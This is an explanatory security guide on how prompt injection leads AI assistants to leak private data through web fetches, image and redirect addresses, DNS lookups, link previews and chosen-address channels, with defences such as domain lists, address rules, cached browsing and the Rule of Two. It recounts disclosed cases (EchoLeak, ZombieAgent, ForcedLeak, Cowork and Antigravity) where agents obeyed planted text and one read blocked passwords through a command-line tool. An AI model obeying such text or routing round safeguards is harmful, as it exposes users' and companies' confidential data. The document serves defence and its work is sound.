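Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* how the demonstration worked. The outsider sent a long email covering many workplace topics, so that its chunks would match many questions. Its instructions seemed to address the human recipient, and Microsoft's filter for prompt injection let them through. When the employee later asked Copilot about one of those topics, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal content. The model followed the email's instructions and put private data into the address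 of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the image without a click, through a Microsoft service it trusted, and the data reached the outsider's server.

Anything in the context window could have leaked, including earlier messages in the conversation and files that Copilot had retrieved. Ravia calls this a "scope violation" because text from an outsider led the model to use data that the outsider had no right to see. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, with Copilot in the role of the compiler.

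Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, which reports a critical severity score of 9.3. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory in June (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*).

Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from an AI product in use, although the only theft was the researchers' demonstration. *Trust No AI* (2024) had already recorded a similar flaw in the same product. Researchers found it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. In that earlier attack, an outsider's email led Copilot to collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. Unlike EchoLeak, the attack required the employee to click on the link.

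Besides blocking the route by which data leaves, a company can stop mixing outsiders' text with internal files. Reddy and Gujral suggest that an assistant should answer from internal sources by default and use external email only when the user asks for it. They reasoned from the published details and did not reproduce the attack or test this defence. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* says that organisations can set Copilot to ignore external emails, whereas Ravia wrote that, as far as his team knew, no setting available to administrators could have prevented the attack. Microsoft's patches may have added this option, since Reddy and Gujral mention reports that they did.

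If Ana's company excluded only email, the rule would let the hostile ticket through. Excluding tickets as well would block her question about the acquisition and the shared customer's complaints.

Microsoft has since fixed other disclosure flaws in the same product. Its 2026 advisory for CVE-2026-42824 describes a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network. It also published *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* that year. Neither advisory gives enough detail to tell whether planted text was the cause, and Microsoft says it has fully mitigated both flaws.

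In EchoLeak, the employee was the only reader of the answer, and Copilot used only material that the employee was entitled to see. Neither a check on everyone who reads the answer nor a perfect check on the employee's own rights would have stopped it. Ana is in the same position when her question retrieves the hostile ticket. The memo's access list determines whether `search_kb` may show her the offer price, but it has no entry for the web address where the assistant might send the price next.

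## How can a tool that only reads the web send data out?

`fetch_url` must send a web server the address of a page before the server can return it, and the model writes that address. In the ticket attack on Ana, the address contains the offer price, so the price has already left the company by the time the page arrives.

### What a request tells the server

Suppose the model asks for a rival's published accounts at this address:

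```
reports.example/accounts?year=2025
```

The part of the address before the slash names the server, and the server receives everything after it. If the model wrote `price=412` instead of `year=2025`, the server might return the same page or an error, but its owner would learn the price either way. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it hides the address only from eavesdroppers.

Developers call a fetch read-only partly because the HTTP standard classes an ordinary page request as "safe", which means only that the sender isn't asking the server to change anything. The server can still record whatever the address contains, and the standard recommends that software support addresses of at least 8,000 characters. A chunk of 800 tokens is roughly 3,200 characters of English, so one request could carry a whole chunk of the memo.

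The assistant can leak the price without including it in an address. An attacker could publish pairs of pages and have the assistant open one page from each pair, depending on the next binary digit of the price. Choosing among N pages conveys log₂ N bits, so a price in whole millions from 1 million to 1,000 million takes about ten choices between two pages. A filter that searched outgoing addresses for the price would not detect the leak.

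### Which component makes the request

The fetch tool is one of several components that can contact an outside server. Some of the others can do so after the model has finished, on machines the company doesn't run.

| Exit | What sends the request | Where a control has to sit |
|---|---|---|
| Fetched page | The fetch tool | The tool's code, or the network it runs on |
| Search query | The search tool | The tool's code |
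| Redirect | The fetch tool, a second time | The same code, before it follows the redirect |
| Name lookup | The company's name resolver | The tool's code before the lookup, or the resolver |
| Image in an answer or message | The reader's browser, chat or email program | The code that displays the text |
| Link in an answer | The reader's browser, after a click | The code that displays the text |
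| Link preview | Usually the chat service's server | The software that posts the message, or the channel's settings |

If a vendor runs the fetch tool, as Anthropic does with its own, the request leaves from the vendor's servers and doesn't pass through the company's firewall.

### Search queries and Notion 3.0

Whoever runs the search engine can see the words in a search query. If Ana asks whether the press has picked up the takeover, the model may put both company names and the word "acquisition" into a query. The search provider then learns of the deal, even with no attacker involved. An outsider normally can't read the provider's logs, so a search tool is a poor way to steal the price unless it also opens web addresses.

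Notion, an application for shared company notes and databases, had this flaw in version 3.0, released in September 2025. Its agent's web-search tool accepted full web addresses as well as search words. The security firm CodeIntegrity demonstrated the flaw with a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report but contained hidden text, according to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025). When a user asked for a summary, the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, followed the hidden text. It read a list of clients and their revenue, built a web address from the data and passed that address to the search tool.

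Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, suggested that Notion could stop data from leaving this way in the short term by making the tool accept only search terms. The Decoder reports that Notion instead widened its detection of planted instructions and made the agent ask the user before opening a suspicious or model-written link. Notion also let administrators switch off the agent's web access, which is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on a detector or a user judging a particular link correctly.

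### Redirects and name lookups

A server can answer a request with a redirect, which supplies a new address instead of a page. Most software follows it automatically. Some reputable sites have an "open redirect", a page that forwards visitors to any address included in the link. The model could write a link to such a page that includes the attacker's address and the price, and `fetch_url` would send the price to the attacker when it followed the redirect. A check on the original link would cover only the reputable site, so the fetching code has to check the new address before it follows the redirect.

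Before the software can connect to a server, it must translate the server's name into a numerical address through the domain name system (DNS). The company's resolver forwards the query until it reaches the name server responsible for that domain, which the attacker may run. If the model requests a page from `412.offers.example`, the owner of `offers.example` can receive the price, 412, as part of the query. A full name can hold only about 250 characters, but a price needs far fewer. A firewall that blocks the subsequent connection does not prevent the leak, because the query has already been sent. To prevent it, the tool's code has to check the name before looking it up, or the resolver has to refuse the query.

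### Images that load with the answer

An assistant can leak data even if it has no web tool. If the application displays images in answers, the model can write an image address that contains the data, and Ana's browser sends that address out when it requests the image. EchoLeak used this method. The control belongs in the code that displays the answer, and it has to act before the browser requests the image.

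hapticpaper's *Notion AI* (2026) summarises a January report by the security firm PromptArmor, in which a job applicant's CV contained hidden instructions. When Notion's assistant updated a hiring tracker, it also inserted an image whose address contained the tracker's text. Notion asked the user whether to trust the address only after it had saved the edit and the browser had requested the image, so the text had been sent out even if the user rejected the edit.

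Microsoft's safeguard also ran too late in the flaw that the company patched as CVE-2026-42824. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) gives details that Microsoft's advisory omits. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's search page, and Copilot treated the search text in the link as instructions. It searched the victim's mailbox and put an email's title into an image address. Microsoft's software converted such images into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the conversion.

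Microsoft had a second defence, a content security policy, which tells the browser which sites a page may load content from. The policy allowed bing.com. Bing's image search accepts the address of a picture and uses Bing's own server to fetch it, so the browser contacted only Bing, and Bing contacted the attacker. Varonis recommends cleaning an answer as the browser displays it and reviewing the list of permitted sites for any that fetch addresses on request.

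Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more ways to get data out of the same product. Each began with an email that the user never had to open. Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты*, a Russian news summary of the research, describes three different senders:

- The user's browser requested an image, again with Bing as a relay.
- Microsoft's background software requested a link inside a file that Copilot had saved, one to eight minutes after the conversation ended.
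- Code that Copilot ran in a sandbox contacted the attacker's server directly, although Microsoft's documentation said the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic.

Microsoft fixed all three between September and November 2026, and the researchers knew of no real attacks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). A company that tests its assistant by watching traffic only while it answers would miss a leak like the second one. It should also test whether a sandbox blocks network access instead of relying on the documentation.

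### Links and previews in chat

An ordinary link leaks data only if the user clicks it. Chat services remove the need for a click when they fetch each link in a message to show its title and a picture. An application that posts to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages, a fix that Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, credits to the security researcher Johann Rehberger.

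The problem persisted in newer assistants. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, leaked data this way when people used it through Telegram with the default settings. A line in OpenClaw's configuration turns the previews off. If Ana's company puts its assistant in a chat channel, the developer should turn previews off in the code that posts messages, so that the model cannot turn them back on.

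### Copilot Cowork's messages to its own user

Microsoft Copilot Cowork is an agent that works across an employee's files, email and chats with that employee's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asks for approval before it sends an email or posts in Teams, Microsoft's chat program. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison discussed in May 2026, shows that the agent does not ask for approval when the recipient is the user.

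The exemption can let data out even when Ana's agent messages only Ana, because the message can include an image from an outside site. The image's address can carry data to that site when she opens the message in Teams or Outlook. In the demonstration, the user had uploaded a skill, a file of instructions for a type of task. Five of its 81 lines were hostile. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, the agent collected download links for recent files and put them into image addresses. Anyone with such a link can download the file without logging in, so a short address can expose a whole spreadsheet. The agent's activity display did not show the content of the message.

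The attack worked in all five trials, though with so few trials the true success rate could be as low as 55 percent, at 95 percent confidence. It also worked when the researchers selected Claude Opus 4.7, which leaked more documents than the automatic setting because it searched more thoroughly. The hostile text was in a skill, which an agent has more reason to obey than a web page. PromptArmor notes that other sources could carry the same text, and that a scheduled task would repeat the leak with nobody watching.

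Administrators can disable the download links by blocking downloads from a SharePoint site or of files with a certain sensitivity label. Users can then view those files only in a browser, and cannot print them or open them in Word or Excel. Removing external images from every message the agent writes, including messages to its own user, would stop data from leaving this way and inconvenience users much less. PromptArmor attributes the risk to the product's design, not to a specific bug.

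### Measuring how often data gets out

Demonstrations show that data can get out but give little evidence of how often an attack succeeds. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured the success rate for one small agent running Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The tests used invented data and only locally hosted software. The user always asked the agent to summarise a web page. The software fetched the page and placed its text in the context window beside a secret, such as a key that gives a program access to a service. The page contained instructions to send the secret to another server.

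The researchers put these instructions in the page's title, description, body or link text. They delivered the page directly or through redirects, and asked for the secret to be sent in one request or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs. They counted the requests that reached the collecting server, so the result did not depend on interpreting the model's words.

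At least one request arrived in 423 of the 480 attack runs, or 88.1 percent (the abstract gives about 0.89), and in none of the 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95 percent of the successful attacks the model's final answer looked normal, so checking only the answer would have missed them. Redirects made almost no difference to the rate. Requests arrived in 238 of 240 runs when the page asked for the whole secret at once, but in 185 of 240 when it asked for pieces, because the small model often lost track of the steps.

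Splitting a secret across several requests is meant to defeat filters that examine one request at a time, because a four-character piece of a key looks like ordinary data. The attacker joins the pieces later. Lan and colleagues report that the first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 96.7 percent of runs without splitting and 26.3 percent with it. That should make filtering harder, but they did not test any filter against the split version. Their results for each combination also count runs in which any request arrived, which is easier than delivering all four pieces. They report a leak within the first three requests in 15.8 percent of split runs, but by their own definition this cannot be lower than the 26.3 percent for the first request alone, so at least one of the two figures is wrong.

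They then tested defences against the unsplit attack, with the instructions in the page's body and 30 runs for each defence:

| Defence | Model tried to send data | Data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt forbidding instructions from web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |
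| Rules against suspicious addresses ("redirect detection") | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The list of permitted domains has the clearest result, because the model tried to send data in every run and the code refused every time. But the attacker's domain was plainly not on the list, and Lan and colleagues warn that real attackers can use permitted sites. The "redirect detection" result is less informative. The test didn't involve redirects, and the rules block any address whose path contains certain words, including "collect", which was in the attack's address.

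The experiment barely tested the two content filters, because the model tried to send data in only seven of 30 runs with the word filter and in none with the other. A filter that examines requests after the model has written them should not change how often the model writes them. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when something monitors them, but their description of the filter includes no way for the model to know about it.

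The second filter measures randomness by Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the value's characters that are character i. It blocks values longer than ten characters that score above 4. But a value of 16 characters or fewer cannot score above log₂ 16 = 4, so this filter could never stop the offer price. Even the 20-character key in the paper's case study scores only about 3.85.

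The 88 percent rate is not an estimate for current products, because the experiment favoured the attacker and covered only one small model. The secret was in plain view, the system prompt was minimal, and the format for tool calls was explicit. Lan and colleagues argue that larger models might do worse because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably, but they tested no larger models. In tests by Ye and colleagues, most models rarely followed ordinary planted commands, though a different form of text still worked on them. Two findings carry over because they don't depend on the model. A check on the final answer does not detect tool calls, and code that refuses a domain will refuse it however persuasive the page is.

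### When the fetch tool reaches inward

A fetch tool can also bring private data in. In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to send a request that the attacker could not send directly. In SearchLeak, for example, Bing's server fetched an address that an outsider had supplied. The danger is greater if the server is inside a company's network.

Suppose the company runs `fetch_url` on an internal machine, and an internal payroll page at `10.0.4.12` requires no login because its developers assumed that only the payroll team's software would contact it. Ben can read the page by asking the assistant to fetch it, without any prompt injection. Unlike `search_kb`, `fetch_url` doesn't check his rights, and the payroll server receives the request from a company machine. The assistant is again a confused deputy, this time misusing the authority that comes from its position on the network.

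Cloud credentials are a more serious target. The large cloud providers give each machine a metadata service, usually at `169.254.169.254`, that only programs on that machine can reach. The service can supply temporary credentials with the machine's cloud permissions. If `fetch_url` retrieves them, they enter the context window, and a second fetch can send them to an attacker. The credentials belong to the machine, so the limits on Ana's and Ben's access do not apply to them. Newer versions of these services require a special header or a preliminary request of another type, which a tool that only fetches pages by address normally cannot send. The company should check that the older version is off.

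The most dependable control is to run `fetch_url` on a machine with no cloud permissions, in a separate network that can reach the internet but no internal system. A mistake in the tool's code then exposes nothing internal. A fetch tool on a vendor's servers is already outside the company's network, unless someone has connected the two.

The tool's code should also refuse private addresses, in this order:

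1. Accept only web addresses, so that the tool cannot open files on its own machine.
2. Check the server's name against the company's rules before looking it up, because the lookup can itself leak data.
3. Look up the name, and refuse if any of the numerical addresses returned is private, belongs to the machine itself or lies in the range that includes the metadata service.
4. Connect to the address that has just passed the check, without a second lookup.
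5. If the server answers with a redirect, return to step 1 with the new address.

The check in step 3 has to follow the lookup because anyone can register a public name that points to `10.0.4.12`. Step 4 prevents DNS rebinding, in which the attacker's name server gives a public address for the check and a private one for the connection. Step 5 covers a public page that redirects to a private one. Common programming libraries follow redirects and repeat lookups automatically, so the developer has to override both. If the traffic goes through a proxy that looks up names itself, the checks have to run in the proxy. The code must cover both IPv4 and IPv6 addresses and compare their numerical values, since the same address can be written in several ways.

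These checks protect the payroll page and the machine's credentials. They would still let the offer price reach the customer who wrote the hostile ticket, because his server has an ordinary public address.

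## Which limits on web fetching hold, and how have they failed?

To keep the offer price inside, the company has to limit which public addresses `fetch_url` may request. Ordinary code can enforce four kinds of limit, listed here from the loosest to the strictest:

- A domain list permits requests only to named websites.
- An address rule permits only complete addresses that the user, a search or another tool has already supplied.
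- A public-index check permits only addresses that an independent crawler, a program that collects pages for a search engine, has already recorded.
- Cached browsing returns stored copies of pages and sends no live request.

Suppose the rival publishes its accounts at `reports.example`, which is on the company's list, and the customer who wrote the hostile ticket owns `offers.example`. The four limits would treat the assistant's requests like this:

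| Page the model requests | Domain list | Address rule | Public-index check | Cached browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's accounts, found by web search | Sent | Sent | Sent if recorded | Stored copy |
| The same address with the price added | Sent | Refused | Refused, or Ana sees a warning | Nothing sent |
| A new `offers.example` address containing the price | Refused | Refused | Refused, or Ana sees a warning | Nothing sent |
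| An existing `offers.example` page, linked in the ticket | Refused | Sent by default | Sent if recorded | Stored copy |

In the second row, the domain list would let the assistant give the offer price to the rival. In the last row, the domain list blocks a request that the two stricter checks can let through, so a company may want to combine the list with one of those checks.

### Lists of permitted domains

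A domain list only guarantees that the first request goes to a listed website. The model can put any text in the rest of the address, so the price stays secret only if no outsider can learn what the listed servers receive.

Developers using Anthropic's web-fetch tool list the permitted domains in a parameter called `allowed_domains`. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, an entry for `example.com` also covers `docs.example.com` and every other subdomain, and a developer can narrow the entry to one part of the site, such as `example.com/blog`. Covering every subdomain is risky when a hosting service gives each customer a subdomain, because a single entry for the service would permit every customer's site. Anthropic also warns that letters from other alphabets can look like Latin ones and make a stranger's domain resemble a trusted one.

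A list of allowed destinations suits tasks that name their sources. *Environment Steering* (2026), which has a model write security policies for agents, treats such a list as a sufficient defence when the user's request names the destination. When the request names no website, the paper instructs the model to write no rule for page visits, because following links is part of the work. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) argues that a fixed list would severely limit systems that depend on broad outside knowledge. Ana's comparison with the rival's accounts needs one domain, but nobody could list in advance the court and supplier websites that her investigation of the acquisition target might lead to.

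A redirect can take a request away from a permitted domain. ChatGPT's older url_safe check always accepted links to bing.com. Bing wraps its search results in bing.com links that forward the visitor, so any site that appeared in Bing had a link that the check accepted. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) reports that ChatGPT displayed images through such links. Tenable told OpenAI in December 2024 and knew of no fix when it published. Checks in a fetch tool's code would not prevent this, because the user's browser loads the image after the application has finished its check.

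A list of allowed domains can also fail when one of them changes hands. Salesforce had told browsers to load images in its AgentForce assistant only from certain domains, but one of those domains had expired. In the ForcedLeak demonstration, which Willison describes, researchers at Noma Security registered the expired domain. They planted instructions in a web form for sales enquiries, and when an employee asked about the enquiry, the assistant put customers' email addresses into the URL of an image on that domain. Salesforce corrected its list and then added a control that stops the agent from producing links to untrusted domains. A company that keeps such a list should regularly check who owns each domain on it.

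Some permitted services accept data from anyone. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, allowed outgoing traffic only to listed domains by default, but Anthropic's API was one of them. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes how PromptArmor used hostile text containing an attacker's API key to make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Johann Rehberger had described the same use of the API's upload service in October 2025, in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, and Oasis Security later included it in a longer attack called "Claudy Day".

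The Cowork traffic went to a permitted domain, but the account belonged to someone else. A list of permitted domains is therefore not enough when one domain serves many customers. A company could prevent this with a proxy that removes any key from an outgoing request and attaches the company's own. `fetch_url` cannot upload files, but an agent that also runs code usually can.

Antigravity, Google's programming tool, had a more obvious gap because its browser's default list of allowed sites included webhook.site, a service that gives anyone a web address and shows them every request sent to it. Willison reports another PromptArmor demonstration, in which hidden text on a web page led the agent to collect passwords and code and send them to webhook.site. Antigravity also blocked its file-reading tools from opening the file that held the passwords, but the agent read it with a command-line tool.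 Google listed data theft through planted instructions as a known issue it was working to fix.

Before allowing a domain, the company needs to know whether outsiders can upload to it, see its visitor records, obtain a subdomain, or make it redirect to or fetch another address. These criteria rule out many popular services. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, expected strong protection from a list of domains that nobody could use to extract data, but called finding such domains tricky.

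### Addresses that someone has already supplied

Anthropic's web-fetch tool fetches an address only if the complete address has already appeared in a user's message, in a result from a tool that the application runs, or in an earlier web search or fetch result. So if a ticket leads the model to add the offer price to an address, the tool rejects the altered address. The tool also refuses addresses longer than 250 characters.

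This rule blocks the most common form of the attack, but a supplied address isn't necessarily trustworthy. Willison noticed on the day of the tool's release that many applications paste outside text into the user's message, and that tool results often contain it too. The company runs `search_kb` as a tool, so the assistant is allowed to fetch any link in a customer's ticket that the search returns.

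The company's own tools can also turn a forbidden address into a permitted one. Suppose `search_kb` answers a failed search with "no results for" followed by the query. The model could search for an address containing the price, and that address would then appear in a tool result. Anthropic confirms in its documentation of November 2026 that text repeated in this way counts as a source by default. This would defeat the rule, since the model could again send anything that fits in 250 characters.

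A setting called `url_sources` lets developers remove sources. A strict version for Ana's company would be:

```
"url_sources": {
  "user_input":          { "type": "all" },
  "client_tool_results": { "type": "none" },
  "server_tool_results": {
    "type":  "only",
    "tools": [{ "type": "tool_reference", "name": "web_search" }]
  }
}
```

The assistant can now fetch addresses that Ana typed or that a web search returned, but it cannot follow links in tickets, internal documents or fetched pages. If a contract in the knowledge base links to a supplier's terms, Ana has to paste the link herself. The developer must also keep retrieved text out of the user's message, because everything there counts as text Ana typed. A hostile ticket could still lead the model to search for pages that the attacker has published, because the model writes the search queries.

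### ZombieAgent and the coffee shop

ChatGPT once had a similar rule: it could not alter web addresses, so planted text could no longer make it add data to a link. Radware, a security company, got around this. Its *ZombieAgent* describes an email that supplied a separate ready-made address for each letter and digit. When the user asked ChatGPT to do something with the mailbox, it read the email and opened, unaltered, the addresses that spelled out private data. The requests came from OpenAI's own servers.

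Requests can arrive out of order, so Radware prepared a separate set of addresses for each position in the message. It reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* notes that Radware gave no details of the fix.

Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* had already described this method, with one fixed address per character, in 2024, when ChatGPT used an earlier check. That check also made exceptions for any subdomain of google.com and any address at openai.com, so Imperva suspected that an open redirect on one of them would bypass it.

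Anthropic's tool had the same weakness until July 2026. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) summarises an attack by Ayush Paul on the ordinary Claude chat application, which remembers facts about its users. The web-fetch tool could follow links in pages it had already fetched. Paul built a coffee shop website that showed Claude links for each letter, and Claude followed them to spell out the user's name, home city and employer. Other visitors saw an ordinary site, so an employee who later opened the page to investigate would have found nothing wrong with it.

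Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem itself, and it paid him no reward. It then stopped the tool from following links in pages the tool had fetched.

The July repair seems to cover the Claude application but not the default settings of Anthropic's developer tool. Anthropic's developer documentation from November 2026 still lists earlier fetch results among the permitted sources. The tool also lets developers exclude those results by name, which would be pointless if it already ignored them. A company that built its assistant on the tool should exclude fetch results explicitly, as the settings above do, and then test with a page of its own whether the assistant still follows links.

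### Addresses that a crawler has already recorded

OpenAI's public-index check lets ChatGPT open an address automatically only if that exact address is already in a crawler's records of the public web. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the crawler has no access to any user's conversations, so an address it has recorded is very unlikely to contain anything from them. If there is no match, the software tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

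OpenAI chose this check over a list of trusted sites partly because of redirects, and partly because strict lists produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them. The check has a similar drawback for pages that a crawler hasn't found, such as a page published this morning or a private link that a colleague sent. Few companies run a crawler, so Ana's company would normally get this check only in a vendor's product.

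The index check would have blocked Paul's website in the form he built. According to dyb's *The Read-Only Lie*, each address on that site was one character longer than the last, with 27 links to choose from at each step. There are 27¹⁰, or about 206 trillion, possible addresses for ten-character names, and no crawler could have recorded them all. An attacker can still get around the check by publishing one short page for each character and waiting for the crawler to find them.

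In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger points out that the owner of a larger blog probably has 36 recorded pages already. The planted text only has to specify which page stands for which character. An attacker could also use thousands of pages, each with its own meaning. OpenAI acknowledges the weakness in its technical paper. Rehberger still considers the check a significant improvement because it makes attacks more complicated.

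OpenAI promises only to prevent an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. It doesn't promise that the page is truthful or free of hostile instructions. Rehberger adds that every part of a product has to use the check. When OpenAI introduced an earlier version of the check in 2023, he found that the Mac and iPhone apps did not use it.

### How much a choice of address reveals

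Address rules and public-index checks both leave the model free to choose among existing addresses. Suppose the attacker owns 36 of them, one for each letter and digit. His server log shows which one the model chose, and a single choice reveals

log₂ 36 ≈ 5.17 bits

where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A company could limit the assistant to five fetches, forbid it to request the same address twice, or deliver its requests in random order. The table shows what five fetches could still convey:

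| Restriction on five fetches | Possible messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 36 addresses, repeats allowed | 36⁵ = 60,466,176 | 25.8 |
| 36 addresses, no repeats | 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32 = 45,239,040 | 25.4 |
| 36 addresses, no repeats, order lost | 45,239,040 / 120 = 376,992 | 18.5 |
| 1,000 addresses, repeats allowed | 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ | 49.8 |

The third row divides by 120 because five different addresses can be arranged in 120 orders. Forbidding repeats reduces what the attacker learns by less than half a bit, and losing the order reduces it by about seven more. Radware avoids both losses by using a separate set of addresses for each position. With five sets of 36, or 180 addresses, the assistant never has to use one twice, the order no longer matters, and the attacker again learns 25.8 bits.

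The attacker needs only about ten bits to identify one of 1,000 possible offer prices. Two fetches, each to one of 36 addresses, can distinguish 36 × 36 = 1,296 prices. If the company forbids fetching the same address twice, they can distinguish 1,260, which is still enough. If the order of the fetches is also lost, only 630 pairs remain and the attacker needs a third fetch. An attacker with 1,000 recorded pages needs only one fetch to learn the price.

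A limit on the number of fetches protects long documents but is poor protection for a short secret. Sending a full chunk of the memo one character at a time would take about 3,200 fetches, but a limit of five would still let the attacker get a five-letter word. By dyb's estimate, Paul's attack needed about 30 fetches at 4.75 bits each, so a limit of five would have stopped it early in the user's name.

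Anthropic's tool has no default limit on the number of fetches, so developers have to set one with the `max_uses` parameter. The count resets with each turn, which is roughly one question and its answer. If Ana asks ten questions in a conversation that contains the hostile ticket, a limit of five allows up to 50 fetches. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, web fetching is on by default and `max_uses` is not available, so a company would have to rely on a domain list or turn the tool off.

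Caching has much the same effect as forbidding repeat requests. If the tool keeps a copy of each page for a few minutes, a second request for the same address in that time doesn't reach the attacker's server. Rehberger suggests both measures as extra obstacles, without claiming that they stop the leak. Anthropic's tool caches pages by default, but it must still contact the server for any page it hasn't cached, and that first request is enough to leak the data.

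Monitoring has a similar problem. dyb proposes an alert for a rapid series of fetches from one site in which each address is one character longer than the last, but ordinary websites with numbered pages can produce a similar pattern. Because the alert requires a series, it would also miss a price sent in two fetches.

### Cached pages and Lockdown Mode

An outsider can't learn which address a model chose if no request reaches the outsider's server. OpenAI uses this approach in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that it introduced for organisations in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) states that browsing uses only cached content, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network.

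If a company builds its own cache and the software fetches missing pages from the web, the model can again send a signal by requesting one. The company should fill the cache on a schedule, or from a list that the model cannot influence. For Ana's comparison, it could download the rival's accounts every night and let the assistant read only those copies.

Cached pages can be out of date. Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes asking Claude for the limits on a Slack message. Claude kept giving 101 rows and 10,000 characters, while Slack's documentation gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters. Trying other models did not help, and Classmethod thought the most likely cause was an old copy in the tool's cache. Ana might compare the offer with last year's accounts without noticing.

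Lockdown Mode restricts more than browsing. As OpenAI documented it in December 2026:

- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers and does not retrieve images from the web.
- Deep research, which gathers material from many websites, and agent mode are off.
- Users cannot give network access to code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace.
- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, though users can still upload their own.

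These restrictions block several of the routes by which data left other assistants, including images that load with an answer. Memory, file uploads and conversation sharing work as before. OpenAI's list does not include ordinary links in an answer, which Ana could still click. Lockdown Mode also does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, so a company that uses both has to restrict Codex separately. Codex's settings include a domain list for this.

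Willison reviewed Lockdown Mode in June and approved of it because it relies on fixed rules instead of a model's judgement, which a clever attack might subvert. He also inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's normal settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker.

### Apps that stay connected

Lockdown Mode's limits on connected apps depend on the type of account. On personal accounts and the business accounts that small teams set up themselves, it blocks live access to outside services, and changes to them, where either would conflict with its protections. In workspaces that an administrator manages, it does not automatically disable every app. OpenAI leaves that choice to administrators because some important work depends on apps, and advises them to enable only trusted apps and the actions people need.

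The help page ranks the risk of data theft through these apps:

| OpenAI's ranking | Apps and actions |
|---|---|
| High, not recommended | Reading or writing through an untrusted app |
| High, not recommended | Writing through a trusted app when outsiders might see the result |
| Medium, use with caution | Writing through a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result |
| Medium, use with caution | Reading through a trusted app |
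| Medium, use with caution | Searching an index that an administrator manages |

OpenAI does not rank any app or action as low risk. An attacker cannot easily send data out through reads from a trusted app, but can use those reads to collect private data and send it by another route. An administrator-managed index reduces live requests to the original service but can still expose sensitive documents.

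The ranking depends on who can see the result of an action, which can be hard to judge from an app's name. Suppose the company connects its support system, which it trusts, and lets the assistant reply to tickets. The customer who wrote the hostile ticket can read any reply to it, so the assistant could reveal the offer price there without requesting a web page. In Lockdown Mode, this action therefore belongs in the high-risk group. Adding an internal note that only support staff can read is less risky, provided the administrator has checked that customers never receive a copy.

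OpenAI says that Lockdown Mode does not stop prompt injections from appearing in the content that ChatGPT processes. Hostile text in a cached page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. If the hostile ticket led the assistant to understate the acquisition target's debts, Ana might advise the company to pay too much, even though no data had left. OpenAI also does not guarantee that data cannot get out, and it names enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques as remaining risks.

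The mode also restricts conversations that involve no private documents. On a personal account, Ana could turn it off for a single chat when she only wanted today's news. In a managed workspace where an administrator has assigned her a Lockdown Mode role, the workspace owner has to remove her from the role to restore access.

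## How can private reading and web access be kept apart?

Lockdown Mode restricts every conversation, even those that involve no private documents. A company can instead ensure that no web request goes out after the assistant has read something private. Hostile text can still hijack the assistant, but the assistant will either have no private data or be unable to send it out.

### The Agents Rule of Two

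Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a rule for designers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session begins when an agent restarts with an empty context window. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent must not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the company must have another reliable way to validate them.

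Willison's third condition covers only outward communication. Meta's version also includes actions that change state, such as deleting a file or editing a record, so its rule covers sabotage as well as theft. `search_kb` alone gives the company's assistant the first two properties, and `fetch_url` adds the third.

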